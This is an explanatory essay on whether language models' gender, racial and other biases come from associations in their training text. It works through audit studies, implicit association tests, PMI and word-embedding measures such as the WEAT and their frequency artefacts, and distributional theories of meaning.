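# Do language models inherit their biases from associations in the text they are trained on?

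## What the explanation claims, and what would count against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous body of human writing and produce text by predicting likely next words, one after another. Their output often differs with the gender, race, religion or age of the people concerned. The usual explanation, called the inheritance explanation, is that these biases come from associations in the human-written text the models learned from. An association is a statistical link between two words or ideas, such as "nurse" and "she", that makes one more likely given the other.

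Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models. They held the candidate's qualifications, experience and job constant and changed only the first name and pronouns. All four models recommended a higher salary target for men, by an average of $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked to rank 25 negotiable terms, the models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. Separately, 500 American adults rated how far each term belongs to a breadwinner or to a caregiver, and their ratings correlated strongly with the gender gap in the models' rankings (an absolute rank correlation of 0.71).

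The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, who helped coin the term "implicit bias", often hears that results like this come from the training data, according to *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, a profile from the Association for Psychological Science. That explanation may well be right about salaries, but the salary experiment does not show it. Born and colleagues list four possible sources of the gap: the pretraining text, later training on human feedback, hidden instructions that an operator puts before the user's question, and the procedure that picks each word. They concede that their audit cannot tell these apart.

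### Lean, stereotype, unequal treatment

People use "bias" for at least three things, and an explanation of one need not explain the others.

In its widest sense, "bias" means a statistical lean, in which a system's output follows probabilities set before it receives the particular input. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, writes this as B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o)). Here P(o) is the probability of an output o before the system receives any input, P(o|a) is its probability given input a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. D is zero when they are identical, so a system that ignores its input has infinite bias. Such bias need not be harmful. For example, nurses tend to wear blue at work, and a system can reflect that without wronging anyone. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan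 (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, likewise use "bias" for any prior information and keep "prejudice" for the harmful part, which they think can be recognised only by its consequences.

A stereotyped association is narrower, linking a trait or role to people because of the group they belong to. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) test for such associations by giving a model the names Julia and Ben and asking it to pick one for each word in a list that includes "wedding" and "office". The model's choices in this task don't benefit or harm anyone.

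Unequal treatment begins when a choice is at stake. The salary gap is one example. Another test by Bai and colleagues provides a second, in which the model must decide which member of a young married couple, Julia or Ben, runs a workshop on weddings and which runs one on management. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct discrimination, which is explicitly based on group membership, from indirect discrimination, which works through proxies. A first name is such a proxy. Resnik also gives a formula for harmful bias, which compares a system's output probabilities with those it would have without the information it should not use. The printed formula takes the reciprocal of the divergence between the two, so a system whose output never changed with the name would score worst. The plain divergence fits the idea better.

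A model can appear unbiased in one of these senses and biased in another. On BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions too ambiguous to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. When Bai and colleagues had the same model label sixteen words "white" or "black", it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models they tested, decisions also leaned towards the stereotype, but less strongly than word pairings. Explaining where a word pairing comes from therefore does not yet explain a difference in decisions, such as a salary gap.

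### How training works

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over a huge body of text. Savcisens (2025) points out in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* that true and false sentences count equally as text to predict. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

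Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may first train it on example answers. They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model generates several answers to a question, people mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. The developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Resnik stresses that they also penalise the first model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because without that penalty it can drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

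Post-training modifies what the model learned in pretraining, and it also adds the judgments of a fairly small number of people following a company's instructions. A bias that came from those judgments would still come from humans, but not from associations in the text that the model learned to predict.

### The implicit association test

Much of the research on bias in models borrows from the implicit association test, which psychologists use on people. Participants sort words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure how strongly the two ideas are linked. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that in the original 1998 experiments,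 the effect size for flowers and insects was 1.35, where 0.8 counts as large. When European American and African American names replaced flowers and insects, it was 1.17 in favour of the European American names. Both samples were small, with 32 and 26 people.

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two readings. Psychologists traditionally took the scores to reveal attitudes that people cannot or will not state. But scores correlate only weakly with people's stated beliefs, and on a newer view the test measures what a person has absorbed from the environment about which groups and traits often appear together. The newer view makes the comparison with language models much closer, because pretraining roughly consists of learning what appears together in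 text.

A chatbot's reaction time doesn't measure bias, so the version for models, Bai and colleagues' exercise with Julia and Ben, counts choices instead. The score is the share of wedding-type words that go to Julia, plus the share of office-type words that go to Ben, minus one. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, an even split 0, and a fully reversed answer −1. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. "Implicit" means less here than it does for people. It means only that the test infers a bias from associations or choices, rather than asking the model for its view of a group as an explicit test does.

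The score also depends on how one runs the model. Apsel and Jones used fifteen stereotypes to compare models with and without "reasoning", a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 0.519 to 0.491. They then tried words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, and found no similar drop. Reasoning evidently does not weaken every association a model has learned. The drop depends on something particular to social stereotypes, and post-training is an obvious possible explanation.

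### A truism and a claim

The claim that a bias "is in the training data" is trivially true if it means only that training contributed to the bias, because training sets the model's parameters and so contributes to everything the model does. One commenter on the forum post *Nothing About LLMs Makes Sense Except in Light of Their Training* wrote, "Of course there's a training based explanation! How could there not be?" In this sense, the claim would be just as true of a model that advised women to ask for more money than men, so it doesn't predict which biases a model will have.

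Attributing a bias to training text can hide a more immediate cause. Banaji and two colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Claude paired pleasant words with their own names and unpleasant ones with a competitor's. APS reports that the preference disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, which lacked a line identifying the model, and returned when they added that line. Training no doubt made the models responsive to the line, but an instruction present at the time of use directly caused the preference.

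The substantive thesis is that associations in human-written text account for this particular bias. Savcisens makes this kind of claim when he writes that prejudices in models are "likely captured from the biased contents of the training data". Arvind Narayanan made an early and stronger version of the claim in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. He wrote that machines that learn from human language will inevitably take in human biases. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan dropped "necessarily" from the published paper's more careful title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

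For any given bias, the substantive thesis breaks down into four steps, each of which could turn out false:

1. The text contains the pattern.
2. Learning to predict the text puts the pattern into the model.
3. The learned pattern drives the model's behaviour.
4. No other source is needed.

The first three seem to hold for age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media present women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. In a University of California article on the same research, Dylan Walsh reports that when ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with less work experience, and that it rated older male applicants as better qualified. These findings are suggestive, but each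 step from online media to the model's output needs its own test.

Checking whether the training text contains a pattern requires access to the text the model learned from, which most companies do not release. If the pattern is missing there, or runs the other way, the explanation fails. Researchers can test whether the model learns the pattern through prediction by changing the text, training again, and seeing whether the bias changes. If the bias stays the same after the supposed source is removed, it did not come from that source. If the bias is much stronger than the one in the text, the text would explain its direction but not its size. It is easy to assume that the association causes the behaviour, because the two tend to occur together. Bai and colleagues found that their word test predicted a model's decisions better than an older measure based on the model's internal representations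 of words, but this is only a correlation. The stronger test is to weaken the association inside the model and see whether, for example, the salary gap shrinks.

The common reply does not address the claim that biases need no source other than the training text. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a line about a talking animal of unstated gender and compared the 23,800 resulting stories with 1,327 that people had written from a nearly identical prompt. The animal was male in 40.6% of the models' stories and 39.9% of the people's, a match consistent with copying, but it was female in only 2.2% of the models' stories, compared with 13.4% of the people's. The models mostly used "it" or no pronoun instead. They also differed sharply from one another. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male and the open model Olmo 3 only 12%, according to UW News' *AI models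 nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training for neutral language reduced the number of female characters, but they cannot confirm this from outside the companies. Their human writers were readers of an online magazine who answered a survey, so the comparison is with people and not with the training text. Still, imitation alone does not easily explain why the models wrote so many fewer female characters than people did.

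Banaji's group asked OpenAI's image generator a hundred times for a realistic picture of a human, and nearly every time got a white, dark-haired man in his thirties. She argues that the training data cannot be to blame, because the word "human" must appear with people of every kind. But no one outside the company has seen the training pictures and captions, and a moderate skew in them could produce the same result if the generator exaggerates it by always returning the most typical case.

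### No accident required

People often explain inherited bias as contamination, in which prejudiced writing got into the training data and the model absorbed it by accident. According to three counterarguments, a model can become biased without any such accident.

Resnik's explanation starts from the training objective. A model that predicts human text well has to reproduce the regularities in it, and the objective doesn't distinguish objectionable regularities from others. On this account, bias results from the objective itself rather than from bad data.

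Another explanation is that the associations reflect the world the text describes. If women hold most nursing jobs, or on average care more than men about flexible hours, a model can learn the difference from accurate and well-meaning reports alone.

The most radical alternative explanation is that a bias can form without any relevant text, from the way a system learns and chooses. This can happen even with invented groups that no one has written about.

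## How word statistics become associations in a model

If language models inherit biases from their training text, some mechanism must turn patterns of word use into something a model stores. Researchers understand this mechanism best in word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than chatbots. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers computed from counts of the contexts in which the word occurs.

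### Counting words that occur together

Imagine sliding a window ten words wide along a body of text and noting which words it contains at each stop. Suppose that among 10,000 windows, 100 contain "nurse", 2,000 contain "she" and 60 contain both. Since "she" appears in a fifth of all windows, chance alone would put it in 20 of the 100 windows with "nurse". It actually appears in three times as many. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of that ratio:

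PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the share of windows that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each one. A score of zero means that two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. For "nurse" and "she", the score is log₂(3), or about 1.58. If "he" appears in 3,000 windows and 15 of those contain "nurse", where chance predicts 30, the score for "nurse" and "he" is log₂(1/2), or −1.

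Dividing by the expected share matters because some words are common everywhere. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia of 2021, so by raw counts most words would look male. The paper measures a word's gender lean by subtracting its PMI with male words from its PMI with female words. This cancels out the word's own frequency, leaving log [P(word | female words) / P(word | male words)]. In the example, "nurse" appears in 3% of the windows with "she" and 0.5% of those with "he", a ratio of 6. Its gender lean is log₂(6), or about 2.58, which equals the difference between its two PMIs, 1.58 − (−1).

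PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once in the 10,000 windows, alongside "she", scores log₂(5), or about 2.3, which is higher than the score for "nurse" but based on a single sentence. PMI can also mislead because people tend not to write down what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting only those phrases would suggest that nurses are more likely to be male than quarterbacks are.

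### How words that never meet become linked

Comparing the company that two words keep gets around some of this. The idea rests on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Suppose that "florist" and "ballet" never occur in the same window, and that they and "plumber" have these invented PMI scores with four other words:

| | she | bouquet | pipes | stage |
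|---|---|---|---|---|
| florist | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| plumber | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ballet | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results to get the dot product, and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

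cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For "florist" and "ballet", the dot product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and both lengths are 2.5, so the cosine is 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36. For "plumber" and "ballet", it is −0.36. Both cosines would be zero without the "she" column, which makes "florist" closer to "ballet" than "plumber" is, even though nobody wrote a sentence about florists and ballet.

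Bolukbasi and colleagues found an indirect association in a word embedding trained on Google News. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their estimate gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Such associations make it harder to check the first step of the inheritance explanation, that the text contains the pattern, because searching the training text for sentences that link two things will miss an association that depends on a third.

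### Compression into an embedding

A table like the one above for the web's vocabulary would have millions of rows and columns, and most cells would be empty or based on a few occurrences. A word embedding replaces each row with a much shorter vector, often of about 300 numbers.

Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, never builds the PMI table. Its "skip-gram" version takes a word, one of its real neighbours and k words drawn at random, then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product is high for the real pair and low for the random ones. Levy and Goldberg proved that this still amounts to compressing the PMI table, a result that *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) builds on. Each word has one vector as a word and another as a neighbour, and training aims for dot products equal to PMI(word, neighbour) − log k. GloVe, another popular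 method, does much the same with the logarithms of co-occurrence counts.

Three hundred numbers cannot reproduce millions of cells exactly. The best approximation keeps patterns that recur in many rows, such as the difference between the words that appear near "she" and those that appear near "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. This regularity is why simple arithmetic on the vectors can solve analogies. "Man" minus "woman" is roughly "king" minus "queen", and also roughly "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

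The paper is famous for the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", but its systematic results are more mixed. The researchers used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten American crowdworkers to judge each. At least half of the judges called 29 analogies stereotyped and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king" among the appropriate ones. The position of occupations along the direction from "she" to "he" correlated at 0.51 with how stereotyped the crowd found them.

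Compression also changes how strong an association is. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the gender lean of words in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia, then used the word counts to calculate what the lean would have been if compression had lost nothing. Compression barely changed the average lean of 200 randomly chosen neutral words, from a calculated 0.125 to a measured 0.119, but raised that of 68 words from stereotyped analogies from 0.253 to 0.450. The lean of "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative numbers mean female.

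The lean of "doctor" was −0.135 in the counts, nearly as female as that of "nurse", and −0.059 in the embedding. So the contrast between nurse and doctor, which most people would call the stereotype, was barely present in direct co-occurrence and emerged almost entirely in the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute such growth to indirect links like the one between the florist and the ballet. They had to estimate two constants to calculate the lean from the counts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the same constants apply to every word, so they cannot explain why the association grew so much for stereotyped words and not at all for neutral ones. The text supplied the indirect links, but the strength of the association could not have been worked out from the text without knowing the method. This is a small case of amplification, in which a model shows a stronger group difference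 than its training text does.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned cosines into a counterpart of the implicit association test, with closeness between vectors in place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant ones (B). It first scores each target word w:

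s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two flowers score 0.3 and 0.1, and two insects score −0.1 and −0.3. The means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so dividing the first by the second gives a d of about 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. To get a p-value, the test regroups the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds that of the original grouping.

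Caliskan and colleagues did not train anything themselves. They downloaded a GloVe embedding that its makers had computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. They took their word lists from the psychologists' own studies, which left them little room to choose words that would give a striking result. All ten of their tests came out in the expected direction:

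| Targets | Attributes | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| The same comparison, with names from a study of job applications | Pleasant, unpleasant (two word lists) | 1.50 and 1.28 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 |
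| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the embedding's d of 1.81 for careers with the 0.72 that psychologists found for people, because d reflects variation among words in the embedding test and variation among people in the human test. The larger value therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more biased than people are. A large d also doesn't show that women's names lie closer to family words than to career words. Both sets of names could lie closer to career words, with a larger difference for men's names.

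The gender lean of 50 occupation words in the embedding correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. For 50 names used by both men and women, the lean correlated at 0.84 with census figures. Much of what the embedding had absorbed was therefore accurate, which fits the idea that ordinary reporting about an unequal world can be enough to produce these associations.

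The program had no labels, human ratings or instructions about groups. For word embeddings, this is good evidence that ordinary text contains these associations and that a simple statistical method can learn them. But nobody changed the text to see whether the associations changed with it, so we cannot tell how much came from the text and how much from the method. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated every test with a word2vec embedding of Google News and again found large effects. The gender associations of occupations correlated at 0.88 between the two embeddings. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one corpus or one program, but a distortion common to both is still possible.

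### What a transformer does differently

In these embeddings, each word has one vector for all its uses. Some first names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped the fifth of their names whose vectors looked least like those of names.

A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, also starts with fixed vectors. It splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them, and looks up a vector for each. It then passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors. After a few layers, "nurse" has a different vector in "the nurse shark" than in "the nurse on the night shift".

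Predicting the next word is still closely related to counting. PMI can also be written as log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)], the log of the factor by which seeing x changes the probability of y. In the earlier example, "she" appears in 20% of all windows and 60% of those with "nurse", the same factor of three. A model that predicts text well has to learn factors like this one, but with the whole preceding passage in place of the single word x.

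Unlike a fixed word vector, a transformer can use the surrounding text to override a word's usual associations. After "The nurse hung up his coat, and then", a competent model will expect "he", because "his" outweighs the words that usually appear near "nurse". The association therefore works more like a default, which matters most when the passage gives no other evidence.

A contextual model has no single vector for "nurse" on which to run the WEAT. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes the usual adaptation, which places the test words in simple template sentences. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) uses templates such as "T likes A" and "T is interested in A", where T is a word like "he" or "women" and A is an attribute. It computes bias from the logarithms of the model's probabilities instead of from cosines. The result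 describes the model's behaviour in those sentences, and other sentences may give a different result.

A model needs context to tell the senses of a word apart, but the association tests that researchers now give to chatbots consist mostly of bare word lists. Apsel and Jones found that letting models reason before answering sharply reduced the association between race and guilt but left the skin-tone association almost unchanged. They suggest that "dark" and "light" have bad and good associations unrelated to people. If so, a model could pair "dark" with unpleasant words because of what people write about nights and moods, and the test would still record a skin-tone bias.

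### When the measurement creates the bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the WEAT can show a bias that is absent from the word counts. In one of their proofs, each set contains only one word. The difference between the two targets then also determines the standard deviation, so d is always exactly 2 or −2, however small the difference. They used this to show that "door" is more male than "curtain" if the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female than "curtain" if they are "woman" and "man". Caliskan and colleagues had at least six words in every set and took them from earlier studies, so this proof does not invalidate their results. It does show that d depends on how cleanly two sets separate and very little on how far apart they are. For example, dividing all four flower and insect scores in the earlier example by a hundred would leave d at 1.79.

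The other proof concerns word frequency. The cosine divides by the length of each vector, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 whose dot product with both "he" and "she" is 4. If the vector for "he" has length 5 and the one for "she" has length 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, and the neutral word looks female. The difference would vanish only if "he" and "she" were equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that this seldom matters for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora, but the Wikipedia counts show that this is not true of the pronouns. The full WEAT is partly protected because it subtracts the result for one set of targets from the result for the other, which cancels any shift common to both. This protection fails when the targets differ in frequency, as majority and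 minority names usually do.

For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model, then made a local model for each area by continuing the training on 500,000 tweets from that area, and ran the WEAT for Black and white names on each local model. Areas with higher WEAT scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the implicit association test, with a correlation of 0.23. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely reduced the relationship. But when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to white ones, the coefficient fell to 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

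One explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, regardless of what people have written about anyone with those names. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare in local tweets, and WEAT scores indicate more prejudice.

In van Loon and colleagues' regression, the WEAT revealed nothing detectable about differences between regions beyond the frequency of names. This does not establish their broader claim that the bias they detected was a complete artefact of the method, because the regression does not measure how much of the average association, across all regions or in a web-sized corpus, is real. Still, minority names are rarer nearly everywhere, so the effect size of 1.41 that Caliskan and colleagues found for names deserves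 more suspicion than their results for flowers or occupations. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in a corpus of 840 billion tokens.

Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so there were no associations left to learn. By the cosine measure, frequent words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. By the PMI measure, words leaned slightly male throughout, with no clear dependence on frequency. But PMI counts only direct co-occurrence, so it would miss indirect associations, as in the example of the florist and the ballet.

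In a companion experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) kept the word order intact but deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word was rare (*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*). The remaining sentences used "he" in the same way as before. Yet in the resulting GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" could rank as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Varying the frequency of "European" relative to "African", and of "poor" relative to "rich", produced similar distortions.

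These findings complicate the inheritance explanation. The shortage of "she" and of Black names is a real property of the text, and arguably a bias in itself. If an embedding turns that shortage into a link between men and frequent words, or between Black people and unpleasantness, the link comes from word frequencies in human writing, not from an association the writing contained.

### Evidence that does not depend on frequency

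Word frequency does not easily explain some of the early results. It could produce the correlation of 0.90 with employment figures only if the frequency of an occupation's name very closely tracked the share of women in that occupation, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

In a recent paper, *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues accounted for word frequency when comparing language models with human behaviour. They used the response times of 802,070 British and American participants in the implicit association test for gender and careers. They first predicted the average times from the participants' country and each word's frequency, length and number of syllables. They then added the associations between the words from 675 variants of language models, one at a time, ranging from simple counts to Llama and Mistral. This improved the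 prediction for 48% of the variants.

Small word2vec models did well. One of the best had only 100 numbers per word and was trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles, but its distances correlated at 0.597 with response times. When the researchers ranked models by how much they added to the basic prediction, nine of the top ten were word2vec models trained on those subtitles. This is decent evidence that text carries the association beyond mere frequency. However, fewer than a third of the word2vec variants improved the prediction significantly, and the best of several hundred can look good by chance. The results were nearly identical in the other half of the participants, but they had sorted the same words, so this does not show that the models would succeed with new words.

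The large language models had higher correlations, averaging 0.459 and reaching 0.659 for a version of Llama 2. But Porshnev and colleagues report absolute values, and for Llama, Mistral and GloVe the correlation was in the wrong direction, with people responding faster to pairs that the model placed further apart. Post-training cannot fully explain this, since GloVe had none. The researchers point out that large models represent names very differently from ordinary nouns and that people respond faster to names, which could explain the strong correlations even if gender had no effect. It does not explain their direction, because the researchers also report that the models' distances were smaller for names, which should have made the correlation positive. These figures are therefore not evidence that large models have inherited the human stereotype. They also come from the models' fixed token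 vectors, before attention has taken any context into account.

Tests that count a model's choices give better evidence for large models because they don't rely on cosines. In the word-pairing task that Apsel and Jones used, the average score without reasoning was 0.413 for GPT-4.1 and 0.462 for Llama 3.3, where zero is an even split. The fifteen stereotypes tested had already produced consistent bias in earlier models, so the averages overstate how biased a model would be on a random topic. But the scores cannot be an artifact of vector length. Current models do pair groups with stereotyped words, and they could have learned to do so from the statistics of their training text.

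## Word distribution and cultural theories of meaning

Computer scientists usually credit the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth with the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Sociologists have since tied it to older theories of how cultures make meaning. How strongly one reads the hypothesis matters a lot to the inheritance explanation. If the meaning of "nurse" is simply the way people use the word, a model that never picked up the link between nurses and women has not fully learned the word, but a model could learn what the word means without the stereotype if use is only a clue to meaning.

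### Harris and Firth

In "Distributional Structure" (1954), Harris compares the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly all the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs (Brunila and LaViolette 2022, *What company do words keep?*). A reader who had never heard of oculists could therefore work out which two words mean the same thing. Harris generalised that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Sahlgren 2008, *The distributional hypothesis*).

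Harris knew that the correlation between distribution and meaning has exceptions. For example, "I bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a meeting with someone from Poland. But he wanted a science of language that did not depend on history, psychology or a separate account of meaning. He located meaning in the restrictions on which words combine, and therefore in departures from equal probability. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures a similar departure by comparing how often words occur together with how often they would by chance.

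When Firth wrote the sentence that textbooks quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", he was describing collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together. He considered collocation only one "mode of meaning" among several. Early in his career he had assisted the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, from whom he borrowed the idea of the "context of situation", which includes the people present, what they say and do, the relevant objects, and the effects of the words. Firth's student T. F. Mitchell applied the idea to market trading in Cyrenaica, now part of Libya, and related the traders' language to the place, the stage of the sale, and the speakers' attitudes, occupations and class.

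An embedding trained on transcripts of haggling would capture the words and almost nothing else. If two nurses share a joke about men in nursing and a hospital manager tells the same joke to a male applicant, the word counts are identical, though the manager's joke may keep the applicant from getting the job. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that the field quotes Firth's slogan but follows Harris in practice.

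### Is distribution a clue to meaning, or is it the meaning?

In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, the sociologist Arseniev-Koehler (2021) separates a weak form of the distributional hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with how people use the word. In the strong form, the pattern of use is the meaning, and people learn the meaning from the pattern. Arseniev-Koehler leans towards a position in between, that people learn part of a word's meaning this way.

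Harris's sentence about correlation expresses the weak form, but he also wrote that linguistic meanings "can only be due to the relations" between the elements of a language. Sahlgren defends something close to the strong form by narrowing the definition of "meaning". He excludes the things words refer to and the ideas in speakers' heads, and argues that distribution fully accounts for the meaning that remains inside language.

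The inheritance explanation needs only the weak form of the distributional hypothesis, because text can pass on a stereotype as long as people's word use correlates with what they associate with a group. The strong form, which Resnik criticises, would remove the distinction between knowing a word and knowing the stereotype. "Nurse" occurs near "patient" because nurses look after patients, and near "she" because most nurses have been women, but a co-occurrence count does not distinguish between these reasons.

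Speakers treat "married bachelor" as a contradiction but "male nurse" as only less expected. A defender of the strong form can reply that this difference also appears in use, since people write "male nurse" casually and hardly ever write "married bachelor" outside philosophy. That is a fair reply, but it relies on much subtler patterns than a cosine between two word vectors can capture. A large language model may be able to learn those patterns, but the success of simple embeddings supports the weak form much better than the strong one.

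### Saussure, Lévi-Strauss and Wittgenstein

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916, held that a sign gets its identity from its differences from other signs. Sahlgren cites Saussure's example of the French "mouton" and the English "sheep". Both can refer to the same animal, but they have different values because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Saussure also compared language to chess. A piece is a bishop because of how its moves differ from those of the other pieces, and no single game changes that.

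Saussure also divided the relations between signs into two kinds, now called syntagmatic and paradigmatic. Syntagmatic relations hold between words that combine, such as "wolf" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry". Paradigmatic relations hold between words that could replace each other, such as "hungry" and "thirsty" in that sentence. Sahlgren uses this distinction to make the distributional hypothesis more precise. Counting which words occur together captures syntagmatic relations, and comparing words by the neighbours they share captures paradigmatic ones. PMI therefore measures syntagmatic relations, and the cosine between two embedding vectors mostly measures paradigmatic ones.

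Opposites fill the same slots in sentences, so a simple distributional model cannot distinguish them from synonyms. This complicates the comparison with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who extended Saussure's approach from language to systems such as kinship. He argued that cultures organise meaning through binary oppositions, pairs of concepts that define each other, such as "good" and "evil". An embedding can show that "rich" and "poor" are related, but an analyst has to decide that they are opposites.

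Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which Firth cited, explains meaning through use. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. The word has its meaning in that activity, which a transcript would leave out even though it would contain the word many times.

All five thinkers reject the idea that words get their meanings one at a time, as labels for things, but they disagree about which relations matter. Saussure and Harris focused on relations between elements of language, and Lévi-Strauss looked for similar closed systems elsewhere in culture. Firth and Wittgenstein included what people are doing when they speak. Saussure started from the system, which he thought individual utterances could obscure, whereas Firth and Wittgenstein started from concrete use. Embeddings combine the two approaches rather awkwardly. The algorithm computes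 them from utterances alone, but blends those utterances into one vector per word, as if a single system lay behind them all.

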